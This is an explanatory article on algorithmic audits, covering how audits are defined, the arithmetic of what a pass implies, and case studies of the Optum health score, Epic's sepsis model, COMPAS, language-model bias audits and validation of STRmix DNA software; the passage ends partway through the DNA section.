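# Algorithmic audits: when they reveal defects and when they give false assurance

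## What an algorithmic audit is and what a pass tells the reader

An algorithmic audit is an independent assessment of a computer-based decision system against stated expectations, meant to hold someone to account for how the system behaves. The system may rank job applicants, choose which videos to recommend, weigh DNA evidence in a criminal case or answer questions as a chatbot. Regulators, consultancies, law firms, academics, journalists and campaign groups carry out these audits. New York City law now requires annual audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires annual audits of the largest online platforms and search engines.

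Algorithmic audits have revealed failures that the systems' owners did not know about or did not disclose. They have also lent credibility to systems that were still defective. A reader who sees only "independently audited" cannot tell which happened, because that depends on what the auditor examined, what standard the auditor applied, what access the auditor had, and what anyone did with the result.

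*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an "independent assessment of an identified audit target" that compares the target with "articulated expectations" for the sake of accountability. Later researchers have adopted this definition. The paper reviews 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, governments, civil society groups, law firms and consultancies. "Independent" means that the auditors work separately from the team that engineered the system, though one company may employ both. The target must be concrete, but an open-source component can stand in for a closed product. For example, auditors of Proctorio, a program that monitors students during exams, tested the open-source OpenCV software on which it runs. Expectations can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as precise as a numerical threshold. The accountability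 requirement excludes much academic work, such as a paper that measures the fairness of a hypothetical model for which nobody is accountable.

Other researchers define audits differently. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, counted any empirical study that investigates a public algorithmic system for potentially harmful behaviour. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), writing as practising auditors in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, require formal access to the system, public criteria and a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. Their definition suits certification well, but it excludes investigations by outsiders who lack access, and with them much of the work that has exposed defects. The broader definition makes "audited" less precise, because the word then covers both a journalist's experiment on a website and a formal inspection of a company's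 records.

### Who carries out the audit

The usual labels for auditors can mislead, because "external" has no settled meaning. Birhane and colleagues classify any auditor under contract to the auditee (the organisation under audit) as internal, including a consultancy the auditee has hired. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call the same consultancy external and reserve "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits whom the auditee has not hired. Lam and colleagues would call the consultancy external only if strict safeguards against conflicts of interest were in place.

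Audits can be grouped simply by who invited the auditor. In an internal audit, an organization's own staff examine a system that other staff built. In a commissioned audit, the organization arranges for an outside auditor, usually pays the fee, and gives access on agreed terms. In an uncommissioned audit, researchers, journalists or campaigners examine the system uninvited. Regulators who investigate under legal powers don't fit neatly into any of these groups, because they need no invitation but can often demand records that a journalist cannot.

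Commissioned auditors can see more of the system, but their work serves a client. Birhane and colleagues found little public evidence of what such audits had changed, partly because firms keep the work secret. One law firm, Luminos.Law, markets its services as "privileged and confidential". Uncommissioned auditors choose their own questions and publish what they like. But they struggle to get data, and after publication they may face retaliation from the company and attacks on their methods.

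Outside auditors still have an important advantage because they can choose what to investigate, including things a company would probably not pay anyone to look for. In 2010, the researcher Benjamin Edelman found what appeared to be hard-coded rules that put Google's own services at the top of some search results, although Google had publicly said it would never use such rules. In his searches, Google Health always came first for health-related keywords. Google stopped ranking its own services first after the finding attracted publicity.

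### What accountability adds

A measurement alone does not hold anyone to account. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, regulator or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These range from fines to a ruined reputation, and they only have to be possible, even if the forum never imposes them.

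An early dispute over SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, illustrates all these elements. Travel agents used SABRE to book flights on many airlines. According to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), agents and competitors noticed that the first flight on the screen was often an American Airlines flight, and often much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The US Civil Aeronautics Board and the Department of Justice opened antitrust investigations. Robert Crandall, the airline's president, told Congress that preferential display of its own flights was the whole point of building the system. In 1984 the Board ordered the operators of reservation systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria determined the order of flights and how each was weighted.

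The agents' observation mattered because bodies with power over the airline took it up. Bovens argues that accountability requires transparency but that transparency is not enough, since information can be open to all without any particular forum examining it. The body that finds a fault can leave the punishment to another. His example is public audit offices, which expose waste and suggest improvements but usually leave enforcement to parliament. Most algorithmic auditors also lack the power to enforce their recommendations, and often no other body will do it for them. Among the academic audits of products, models and algorithms that Birhane and colleagues collected, only 14% of abstracts contained the word "accountability".

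Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) reach a similar view in *Outsider Oversight*, which draws on how audits are designed in finance, health and environmental regulation. They conclude that audits alone are unlikely to produce accountability for algorithms, and that the institutions around the auditor need as much attention as the audit.

### The steps of an audit, and how each can lose a defect

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into discovering possible harms, choosing standards, analysing performance and communicating results. Adding access, judgement and consequence as separate stages is useful, because a defect can be overlooked at those points too.

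1. Target. The auditor settles which system, version and stage of use to examine. A defect in any other stage goes unseen.
2. Criteria. The auditor fixes the tests or conditions that the system must meet. A defect that no criterion covers cannot count against the system, and loose criteria may let it through anyway: Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, found that five audits of forensic DNA software could all claim to comply with a US standard while falling short of its aims.
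3. Access. The auditor obtains whatever the auditee, the law or ingenuity allows. With black-box access, which means sending inputs and seeing outputs, an auditor can observe behaviour but, as Cen and Alur point out, cannot learn what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.
4. Measurement. The auditor runs the tests. Too few cases, or unrealistic ones, and the defect may not show.
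5. Judgement. Someone has to decide whether, say, a 3% error rate is a failure or normal operation.
6. Publication. According to Lam and colleagues, most auditing efforts publish neither their outcomes nor their procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients.
7. Consequence. The owner corrects the defect, or a forum makes the owner do so, or the defect stays where it was with a report attached.

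The choice of what to test, made before any testing starts, can limit an audit more than it may seem. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) draws this point from research on hiring discrimination. Most field experiments on hiring stop at the callback, the employer's invitation to an interview. An analysis of more than 100 such studies found only 13 that followed applicants as far as a job offer, and those 13 showed substantial further discrimination after the callback. The other studies were accurate about callbacks but gave only a "thin slice" view of the process, so anyone who took them as a measure of the whole would have underestimated the discrimination. An audit of résumé-screening software has the same limitation if it ignores the manager who reads the shortlist.

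A single setting can change an audit's result. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition product and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had used a confidence threshold of 80%, when the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default. An auditor using 99% should have seen fewer false matches, and could have reported a much better result without making any error. Vecchione and colleagues favor testing under actual rather than ideal conditions of use. That seems right for an audit meant to protect the public, because police officers may never change the default.

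### Field tests and financial audits

Algorithmic auditing grew out of two earlier practices with rather different purposes. The older one began in the United States in the 1940s and 1950s, when civic organisations worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. Civil rights had little statutory protection then, so the groups relied on persuasion, which required evidence. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person tests, in which people went through the process of looking for a home so that researchers could compare how agents and landlords treated them. The tests showed widespread discrimination against Black tenants and buyers and influenced federal policy.

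Researchers later moved to correspondence studies, which replace the human tester with a letter or résumé. This gives them tighter control over what differs between two applicants than live testers allow. In the best-known example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent four résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, varying the names to signal race. The fictitious Black applicants received markedly fewer callbacks than equally qualified white applicants.

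Sandvig and colleagues proposed in 2014 to use this method on internet platforms. They stressed that such an audit is a field experiment and has little to do with accounting. Its subjects do not know they are being tested, so they cannot change their behaviour to look better. Housing tests estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, whereas an algorithm audit would examine a particular company's system. The audit would have to be systematic, because platforms personalise what they show and one odd recommendation to one user might have many causes. A 2021 review by Bandy covered 62 studies of public-facing systems, of which 29 dealt mainly with distortion, such as search results that favour certain news outlets, and 21 with discrimination.

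The other model was financial auditing, in which an organisation presents its accounts and an auditor gives investors, lenders and regulators some confidence in them. Lam and colleagues base their framework on this practice and say its purpose is to provide "comfort" through assurance and certification. A financial-style auditor sets out to support a statement that others will rely on, whereas a field tester looks for a fault and certifies nothing if the test is inconclusive. A company that announces its algorithm has passed an audit draws on the authority of financial auditing, even if the testing was a small experiment.

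Critics questioned that authority well before anyone audited algorithms. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Michael Power (1999) described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when medical, environmental, teaching and "value for money" audits joined the financial kind. He traced it to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that what people expect of audits doesn't fit well with what audits can do. Checking can become a ritual when carrying out a check satisfies the demand for control, whether or not the check could have found anything. Audits also change the organisations that undergo them, because work has to take a form that an auditor can examine.

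Lam and colleagues discuss a related idea from Power, the "regress of mistrust". If auditors do not disclose their procedures, nobody can measure how well those procedures work. People who distrusted the company must then decide whether to trust its auditor, who in turn needs auditing. Financial auditors have overseers, including the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States. Power's argument is about institutions in general and does not show that any particular audit is worthless, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that the checking works rather than evidence that it took place.

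### Audit washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu's 2022 policy paper, *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, argues that an inadequate audit of an algorithmic system gives false assurance that the system complies with laws and norms, and lets the company claim credit for work it has not done. This danger is now called audit washing, a term modeled on greenwashing.

Writers disagree over whether the term implies intent. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes a practice by which powerful interests create an impression of accountability without the substance. Jin and colleagues use the term when a badly designed or executed audit lends credibility to an inadequate system, even if nobody is dishonest. This wider meaning is more useful because outsiders can rarely prove a motive, and a judge, job applicant or hospital that relies on an unsound audit suffers the same harm whether or not anyone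 meant to deceive.

False assurance can come from a company's deception or from an honest auditor's weak method, and the two need different remedies. A company that wants to deceive can steer the auditor towards its safest product, withhold awkward records or quote one favourable sentence from a critical report. Legal liability, independent selection of auditors and compulsory publication might all deter this, but they would not help much if the auditor's method is weak.

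The weaknesses of an honest audit can be very hard to see, even for the auditor. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) examines audits that check whether a benchmark, a standard set of test questions for AI models, measures what it is supposed to measure. Auditors often do this by making small changes to the questions and watching whether the scores move. The researchers audited their own procedure on five safety benchmarks and two openly available language models. They found five classes of failure in which details of the implementation could produce the conclusion by themselves, and a reader who saw only the reported numbers could not have noticed. When they applied a six-point check on the quality of the evidence, none of their results qualified as confirmatory. This is a small case study, and the researchers present the five classes as a starting list.

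### The arithmetic of a pass

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure that starts from a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the presumption is that the system complies, a pass means only that the auditor did not find enough evidence that it doesn't. Such a test can wrongly flag a sound system or pass a defective one.

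Two quantities describe how often it gets things right. The sensitivity of an audit is the probability that it reports a defect when there is one. Its specificity is the probability that it passes a system when there is none. A defective system therefore passes with probability 1 − sensitivity, and a sound system passes with probability equal to the specificity. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

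odds of a defect after a pass = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of systems of some type have a serious defect. Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 are defective and 700 are sound. The table compares an audit that catches 40% of the defective systems with one that catches 90%. Both audits correctly pass 95% of the sound systems (a specificity of 95%).

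| | Sensitivity 40% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Defective systems that pass | 180 | 30 |
| Sound systems that pass | 665 | 665 |
| All systems that pass | 845 | 695 |
| Chance that a system with a pass is defective | about 21% | about 4% |

Both audits report the result as "passed", but a system that passes the weaker one still has about a one-in-five chance of a serious defect, down from 30% before the audit. An audit with a sensitivity of 5% and a specificity of 95% would be a ritual in Power's sense. It would flag defective and sound systems equally often, so a pass would leave the chance of a defect unchanged at 30%.

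Specificity matters much less here. If it fell from 95% to 80%, the chances of a defect after a pass would rise only to about 24% and 5%. When an audit reports a defect, specificity matters more than sensitivity. With 40% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a system that fails the audit has a 77% chance of being defective; with 80% specificity, the chance drops to 46%. So an audit that misses many defects can still provide strong evidence when it finds one, as long as it rarely raises false alarms. Much uncommissioned work is of this type, so it can show convincingly that a system is defective but can't justify certifying one.

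An audit can have a sensitivity of only 40% without gross incompetence. Suppose each of the five steps from target to judgement has an 83% chance of not missing a defect, independently of the others. The audit would then detect the defect about 39% of the time. To reach 90%, each step would need about a 98% chance of not missing it.

Sample size has a similar effect. If a system fails badly in one case in 1,000, an auditor who tests 500 randomly chosen cases has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one failure. It takes about 2,300 cases to raise that chance to 90%.

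An audit's sensitivity depends on the defect. A test that compares selection rates between men and women may be very good at finding a large gap, poor at finding a small one and useless for finding a leak of applicants' personal data. The prior chance of a defect is usually a guess that will differ between readers, but the factor by which a pass should change that guess depends only on the audit. A pass means little unless the reader knows which defects the auditor looked for, how large or frequent they had to be to show up, and how many cases the auditor tried.

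## How audits have exposed hidden failures

Three audits published between 2016 and 2021 found serious faults in software that American hospitals and courts were already using: a score for choosing patients who need extra care, a sepsis alarm, and a prediction of which defendants will commit new crimes. The companies that made all three had test results showing that their products worked, and the auditors mostly did not dispute the calculations. But when the auditors compared the scores with a different record of what had happened to the same kinds of people, the products looked much worse.

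### A health score that measured spending

Many US health systems run care programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to select the patients with the greatest needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one of the most widely used products in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers did not name the manufacturer, but Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

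The audit covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The researchers had each patient's risk scores, insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. They also knew the algorithm's inputs and what its developers had trained it to predict, both of which an auditor with only black-box access would have had to guess.

The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also indicated more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at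 any given score.

The algorithm did not use race, but its label, the quantity it was trained to predict, caused the problem. The label was a patient's total medical costs over a year, used as a stand-in for need. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on white patients who are just as ill, by an average of $1,801 a year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including transport and work commitments that make care harder to reach, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted costs accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

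Predicted costs were also the usual measure of such algorithms' accuracy, so accuracy checks could not reveal the problem. The Society of Actuaries used that measure in 2016 to evaluate ten widely used algorithms, including this one. Patients with the same score went on to cost about the same whatever their race: at the median score, $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. UnitedHealth responded to the audit by welcoming the researchers' accurate finding that the model was "highly predictive of cost".

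To measure the gap, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A redesigned product might not raise the share that much, because the simulation used race and actual illness, which the model would not have. The more practical result comes from three new models the researchers trained on the hospital's data, without race, which differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of scores.

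| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but the new version predicted spending less accurately. Doctors' judgement had not corrected the original algorithm's under-selection of Black patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled in the programme, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each band of scores.

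The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result: Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tested a version trained to predict a combination of health and costs, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, in the company's data. They planned to put the improvement into a future version. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth in October 2019 without waiting for that version, telling it to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the findings.

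Researchers have since tried to make this kind of check easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for comparing possible labels before anyone builds the full model. In a test on the same choice between costs and chronic conditions, AEquity needed only 1,024 patients to identify the less biased label.

### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

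Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

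Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%. The hospital had set the alarm to sound at a score of 6 or more, within the range that Epic suggested. It sounded in 6,971 stays (18%), and 843 of those patients had sepsis. The alarm missed the other 1,709 cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. A patient's chance of having sepsis was about 12% after an alarm and about 5% without one, compared with about 7% overall. The model also added little to what staff already knew, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics.

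Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected that this rewards a model for finding sepsis that clinicians have already recognised, even though they miss some cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that antibiotics were also among the model's inputs. A doctor's suspicion of sepsis could therefore affect the score. The 2021 team used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

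Including late scores can make a poor alarm look good. In a later study of 77,000 patients at the same health system, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from every stage of the hospital stay, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that hospitals must tune the model before using it, and that Michigan's low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wanted to flag many patients. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but the model would then miss even more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. Nor would the AUC improve, because it covers all thresholds. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, because performance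 does vary between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside validations of the first model have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Epic's best figure was therefore attainable at some sites, but a hospital could not know whether it would get 0.83 or 0.47 without checking.

In 2022, Epic released a new version that used Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition of sepsis, and let each hospital adjust the model using its own patients' records. The audit may not have been the only reason for the changes. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that work had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared.

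Wong and colleagues tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. This time, Epic's own results broadly matched those of the outside researchers, with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. False alarms were still common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

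### COMPAS and the choice of a fairness standard

COMPAS is a commercial product that scores a defendant's risk of committing another crime on a scale of 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, had published a validation study in which the score ranked pairs of defendants correctly 68% of the time, with little difference between white (69%) and Black (67%) defendants.

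In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a US news organisation, examined the COMPAS algorithm's mistakes and whom they affected. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they used Florida's open-records law to obtain scores for 18,610 people, kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The error analysis used 7,214 defendants with at least two years of follow-up. It treated a medium or high score (5 or more) as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

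| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Predictive value: of those with a medium or high score, the share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate: of those who did not reoffend, the share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: of those who reoffended, the share with a low score | 28% | 48% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a medium or high score. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

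Northpointe reanalysed the data and "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in equivant's *Response to ProPublica* (equivant now owns the Northpointe product line). Its defence rested on two other standards, accuracy equity (the score ranks defendants equally well in each group) and predictive parity (its predictions come true equally often in each group). The reporters' own figures largely support the company on both. They found that COMPAS ranked 62.5% of pairs correctly among white defendants and 62.3% among Black defendants, and the predictive values in the table differ by only four points.

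An example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 8 |
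| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |

The tool has the same predictive value and false negative rate in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. To raise group B's false positive rate to 40%, matching group A's, the tool would have to wrongly flag 32 of the 80 people in group B who would not reoffend. Then only 12 of the 44 people flagged in group B would reoffend, and the predictive value for that group would fall from 60% to 27%.

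The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let *p* be the base rate (the share of a group who reoffend), *S* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and *V* its predictive value. The tool correctly flags a fraction *Sp* of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − *V*)/*V* wrong ones, and the wrong ones all fall on the fraction 1 − *p* who do not reoffend. So:

false positive rate = *S* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V*

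Suppose a tool detects the same share of true cases in two groups, and the same share of the people it flags in each group are true cases. If true cases are more common in one group than the other, the false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Alexandra Chouldechova published a result of this kind in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related one in 2016.

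The formula also shows that most of the Broward gap comes from differences in base rates. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been about 27%, close to the actual 23% and far from the 45% for Black defendants. Most of the disparity would therefore remain in any tool of similar accuracy that satisfied Northpointe's standard.

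This does not settle whether the standard is the right one. Predictive value matters to a judge who has a defendant's score and wants to know how often people with that score reoffend. The false positive rate matters more to a defendant who would not reoffend but may be detained anyway. An auditor can calculate both, but choosing which should decide the audit's verdict is a question of law and policy.

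The base rates are also open to question, because the records show arrests, not crimes. Obermeyer and colleagues note that recorded crime partly reflects how closely the police watch different groups. If officers arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, equal predictive value could hide a bias, just as equal costs did in the health score. The two sides were closer on overall accuracy than their argument suggests. Northpointe's study cited a rule of thumb that an AUC of 0.70 or more is satisfactory, but its own result of 0.68 and the reporters' lower figures all fall short.

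Other researchers have reused the Broward data to study questions neither side had raised. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), for example, compares the score's accuracy and outcomes for Hispanic and non-Hispanic defendants.

### Stereotypes in AI agents' everyday choices

Auditors of language models have faced the same problem of choosing a comparison. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5. If only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. White applicants passed more often if the cut-off was 4, and the groups were nearly equal if it was 3. These comparisons could not separate bias from real differences between applicants, so the researchers changed the names and pronouns in each application and kept the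 qualifications the same, as in the résumé experiments on human employers. Eight models generally gave moderately higher ratings to the female and minority versions.

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to agents, which are language models that make choices and carry out tasks for a user. Most audits of such models have examined high-stakes decisions such as hiring. A model can answer questions about a social group neutrally and still act on stereotypes, so a developer who only reads its answers may miss the problem.

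The researchers took 268 activities from a US government survey of how Americans spend their time and paired each one with race, gender identity and political ideology, for a total of 804 pairings. For each pairing, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then played 20 invented people from each group, and the researchers compared how often each group chose each option. Two researchers read the scenarios without knowing which trait was being tested, to catch wording that gave it away.

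The groups' choices differed by a statistically significant amount in 506 scenarios, which covered all 17 of the survey's categories of activity. Some patterns recurred across unrelated scenarios. In 20 scenarios, the personas could choose between a formal and an informal channel, such as booking childcare through an online portal or texting the provider. Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal channel 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian personas. An agent that made such assumptions about its users could steer some of them away from official services without mentioning race.

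The figure of 506 came from a deliberate search for bias, so it does not estimate how common the bias is. If a scenario showed no difference, the model could write a replacement up to three times. With four attempts at a 5% significance level, chance alone could produce up to about 150 positive results from 804 pairings, which leaves several hundred that chance does not easily explain. The choices were hypothetical and the people invented, so the audit shows that the model treats groups differently, but not that any user was harmed.

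### What the auditors did differently

The three older audits all used records of what later happened to real people. The staff who used the software could not have seen these patterns for themselves. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, clinicians see sepsis alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge accuracy across a population. A judge who sees one defendant's score is in the same position. The audits had to match thousands of scores to outcomes to show who was missing out on care or getting a false alarm.

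The auditors also chose their own question. The team that studied the health score took no money from the manufacturer and had no contact with it until the analysis was complete. Such independence was unusual for court software. A 2013 review of 19 tools for predicting reoffending, which ProPublica cites, found that most had only one or two US validation studies, often by the tool's own developers. The researchers who audited commercial face analysis also chose their own comparison, and their findings led vendors to improve their products.

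In each case, the audit made a comparison that the owner's published checks had left out. Optum's model predicted costs well, so the researchers compared its scores with how ill patients were. Epic's model agreed with clinicians, so the Michigan team checked how well it identified sepsis before clinicians had recognized it. Northpointe had compared how well COMPAS ranked defendants of different races, and the reporters counted its errors. The Michigan team and the reporters needed the scores, the outcomes, and a reason to doubt that the owner had measured the right thing, but they did not need to see inside the software.

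## Audit standards that can be met without testing what matters

The auditors of the health score, the sepsis alarm and COMPAS chose their own comparisons, but many other auditors follow a published standard that lists the tests they must run. A good standard makes audits more consistent and stops auditors from skipping awkward questions. But if a standard is loosely worded, an auditor can meet every requirement without running the test that would have exposed a defect. The best-documented example is a standard for the DNA software that US crime laboratories use.

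### The software and its likelihood ratio

Crime labs compare DNA at a set of standard locations. At each location a person has at most two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. A swab from a gun often contains DNA from several people, and then the alleles are hard to sort out: three alleles at one location could come from two people or from three. Probabilistic genotyping software tackles such mixtures with a statistical model. It reports a likelihood ratio (LR):

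LR = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed / probability of the same data if an unknown person contributed instead

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the suspect's DNA is in the sample, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that it isn't. The ratio multiplies whatever odds the other evidence supports. If those odds are 1 to 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 10, which is still far from certainty.

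Before running the program, an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to the sample. People share many alleles, so a mixture of five people can look like a mixture of four. If the estimate is wrong, the program compares two explanations that are both false.

STRmix is one of the two leading programs. Jin and colleagues cite its developers' claim that, by March 2025, 91 US labs used it and labs worldwide had applied it in more than 690,000 cases. Before a lab uses such a program on real evidence, it must carry out an internal validation study, in which staff prepare mixtures of known composition and check whether the program includes contributors and excludes non-contributors. Jin and colleagues treat this study as an audit. One of its main purposes is establishing the operational range, meaning the kinds of sample on which the lab has shown the software works acceptably.

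### Five reports, all arguably compliant

The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) Standards Board sets out the requirements for these studies in its *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), known as ASB 018. In the board's standards, "shall" marks a mandatory provision and "should" a recommendation. The lab's own DNA technical leader reviews and approves the evidence of compliance.

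Jin and colleagues searched a voluntary public repository for validation reports. They expected roughly 100 to exist for STRmix in the United States, but found five, totaling more than 280 pages. Two came from New York City's medical examiner (2016 and 2021), and one each from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (2018), the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office (2019) and the Maryland State Police (2024).

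The researchers turned the standard's "shall" statements into questions and read ambiguous wording as permissively as possible. For example, they accepted two samples as "sufficient studies" if the samples captured at least one source of variation. One requirement was impossible to fail. It forbids a lab's study from going beyond the conditions in the developer's own ("developmental") validation, but the board defined developmental validation so broadly that the lab's study could count as one.

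All five reports complied on this reading, but only Maryland's lab had claimed compliance. Three of the reports predate the standard, and New York's 2021 report does not mention it. The result therefore suggests that labs could meet the standard without changing what they already did, but it does not show whether ASB 018 made audits better or worse, or whether a strict assessor would have passed all five. The researchers also did not test STRmix, so they did not show that it gave a wrong answer in any particular case.

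Some labs may read the requirements more strictly. According to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details*, the state's Austin laboratory listed ASB 018 as only partly implemented from October 2023 until May 2025, because it had not yet met the provisions on documentation and conformance.

Jin and colleagues inferred the board's goals from the standard and an accompanying factsheet, because the board never set them out in one place. AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018* carries a notice that such factsheets are not meant to interpret a standard, so a lab could object that it was never required to meet some of those goals. Two of the researchers, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, also frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software. Their experience helped the team decide which practices to look for, but their testimony also gives them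 a position in the dispute.

### What the wording let labs leave out

The most serious gap is that an audit can leave out the analyst's estimate of the number of contributors. Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number, which the labs knew because they had made the mixtures. In a real case nobody knows that number, so the analyst has to estimate it. New York's 2021 audit used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. For several of those samples, the software then wrongly indicated that a true contributor was absent. An audit that supplies the correct number cannot detect such errors, however many samples it includes.

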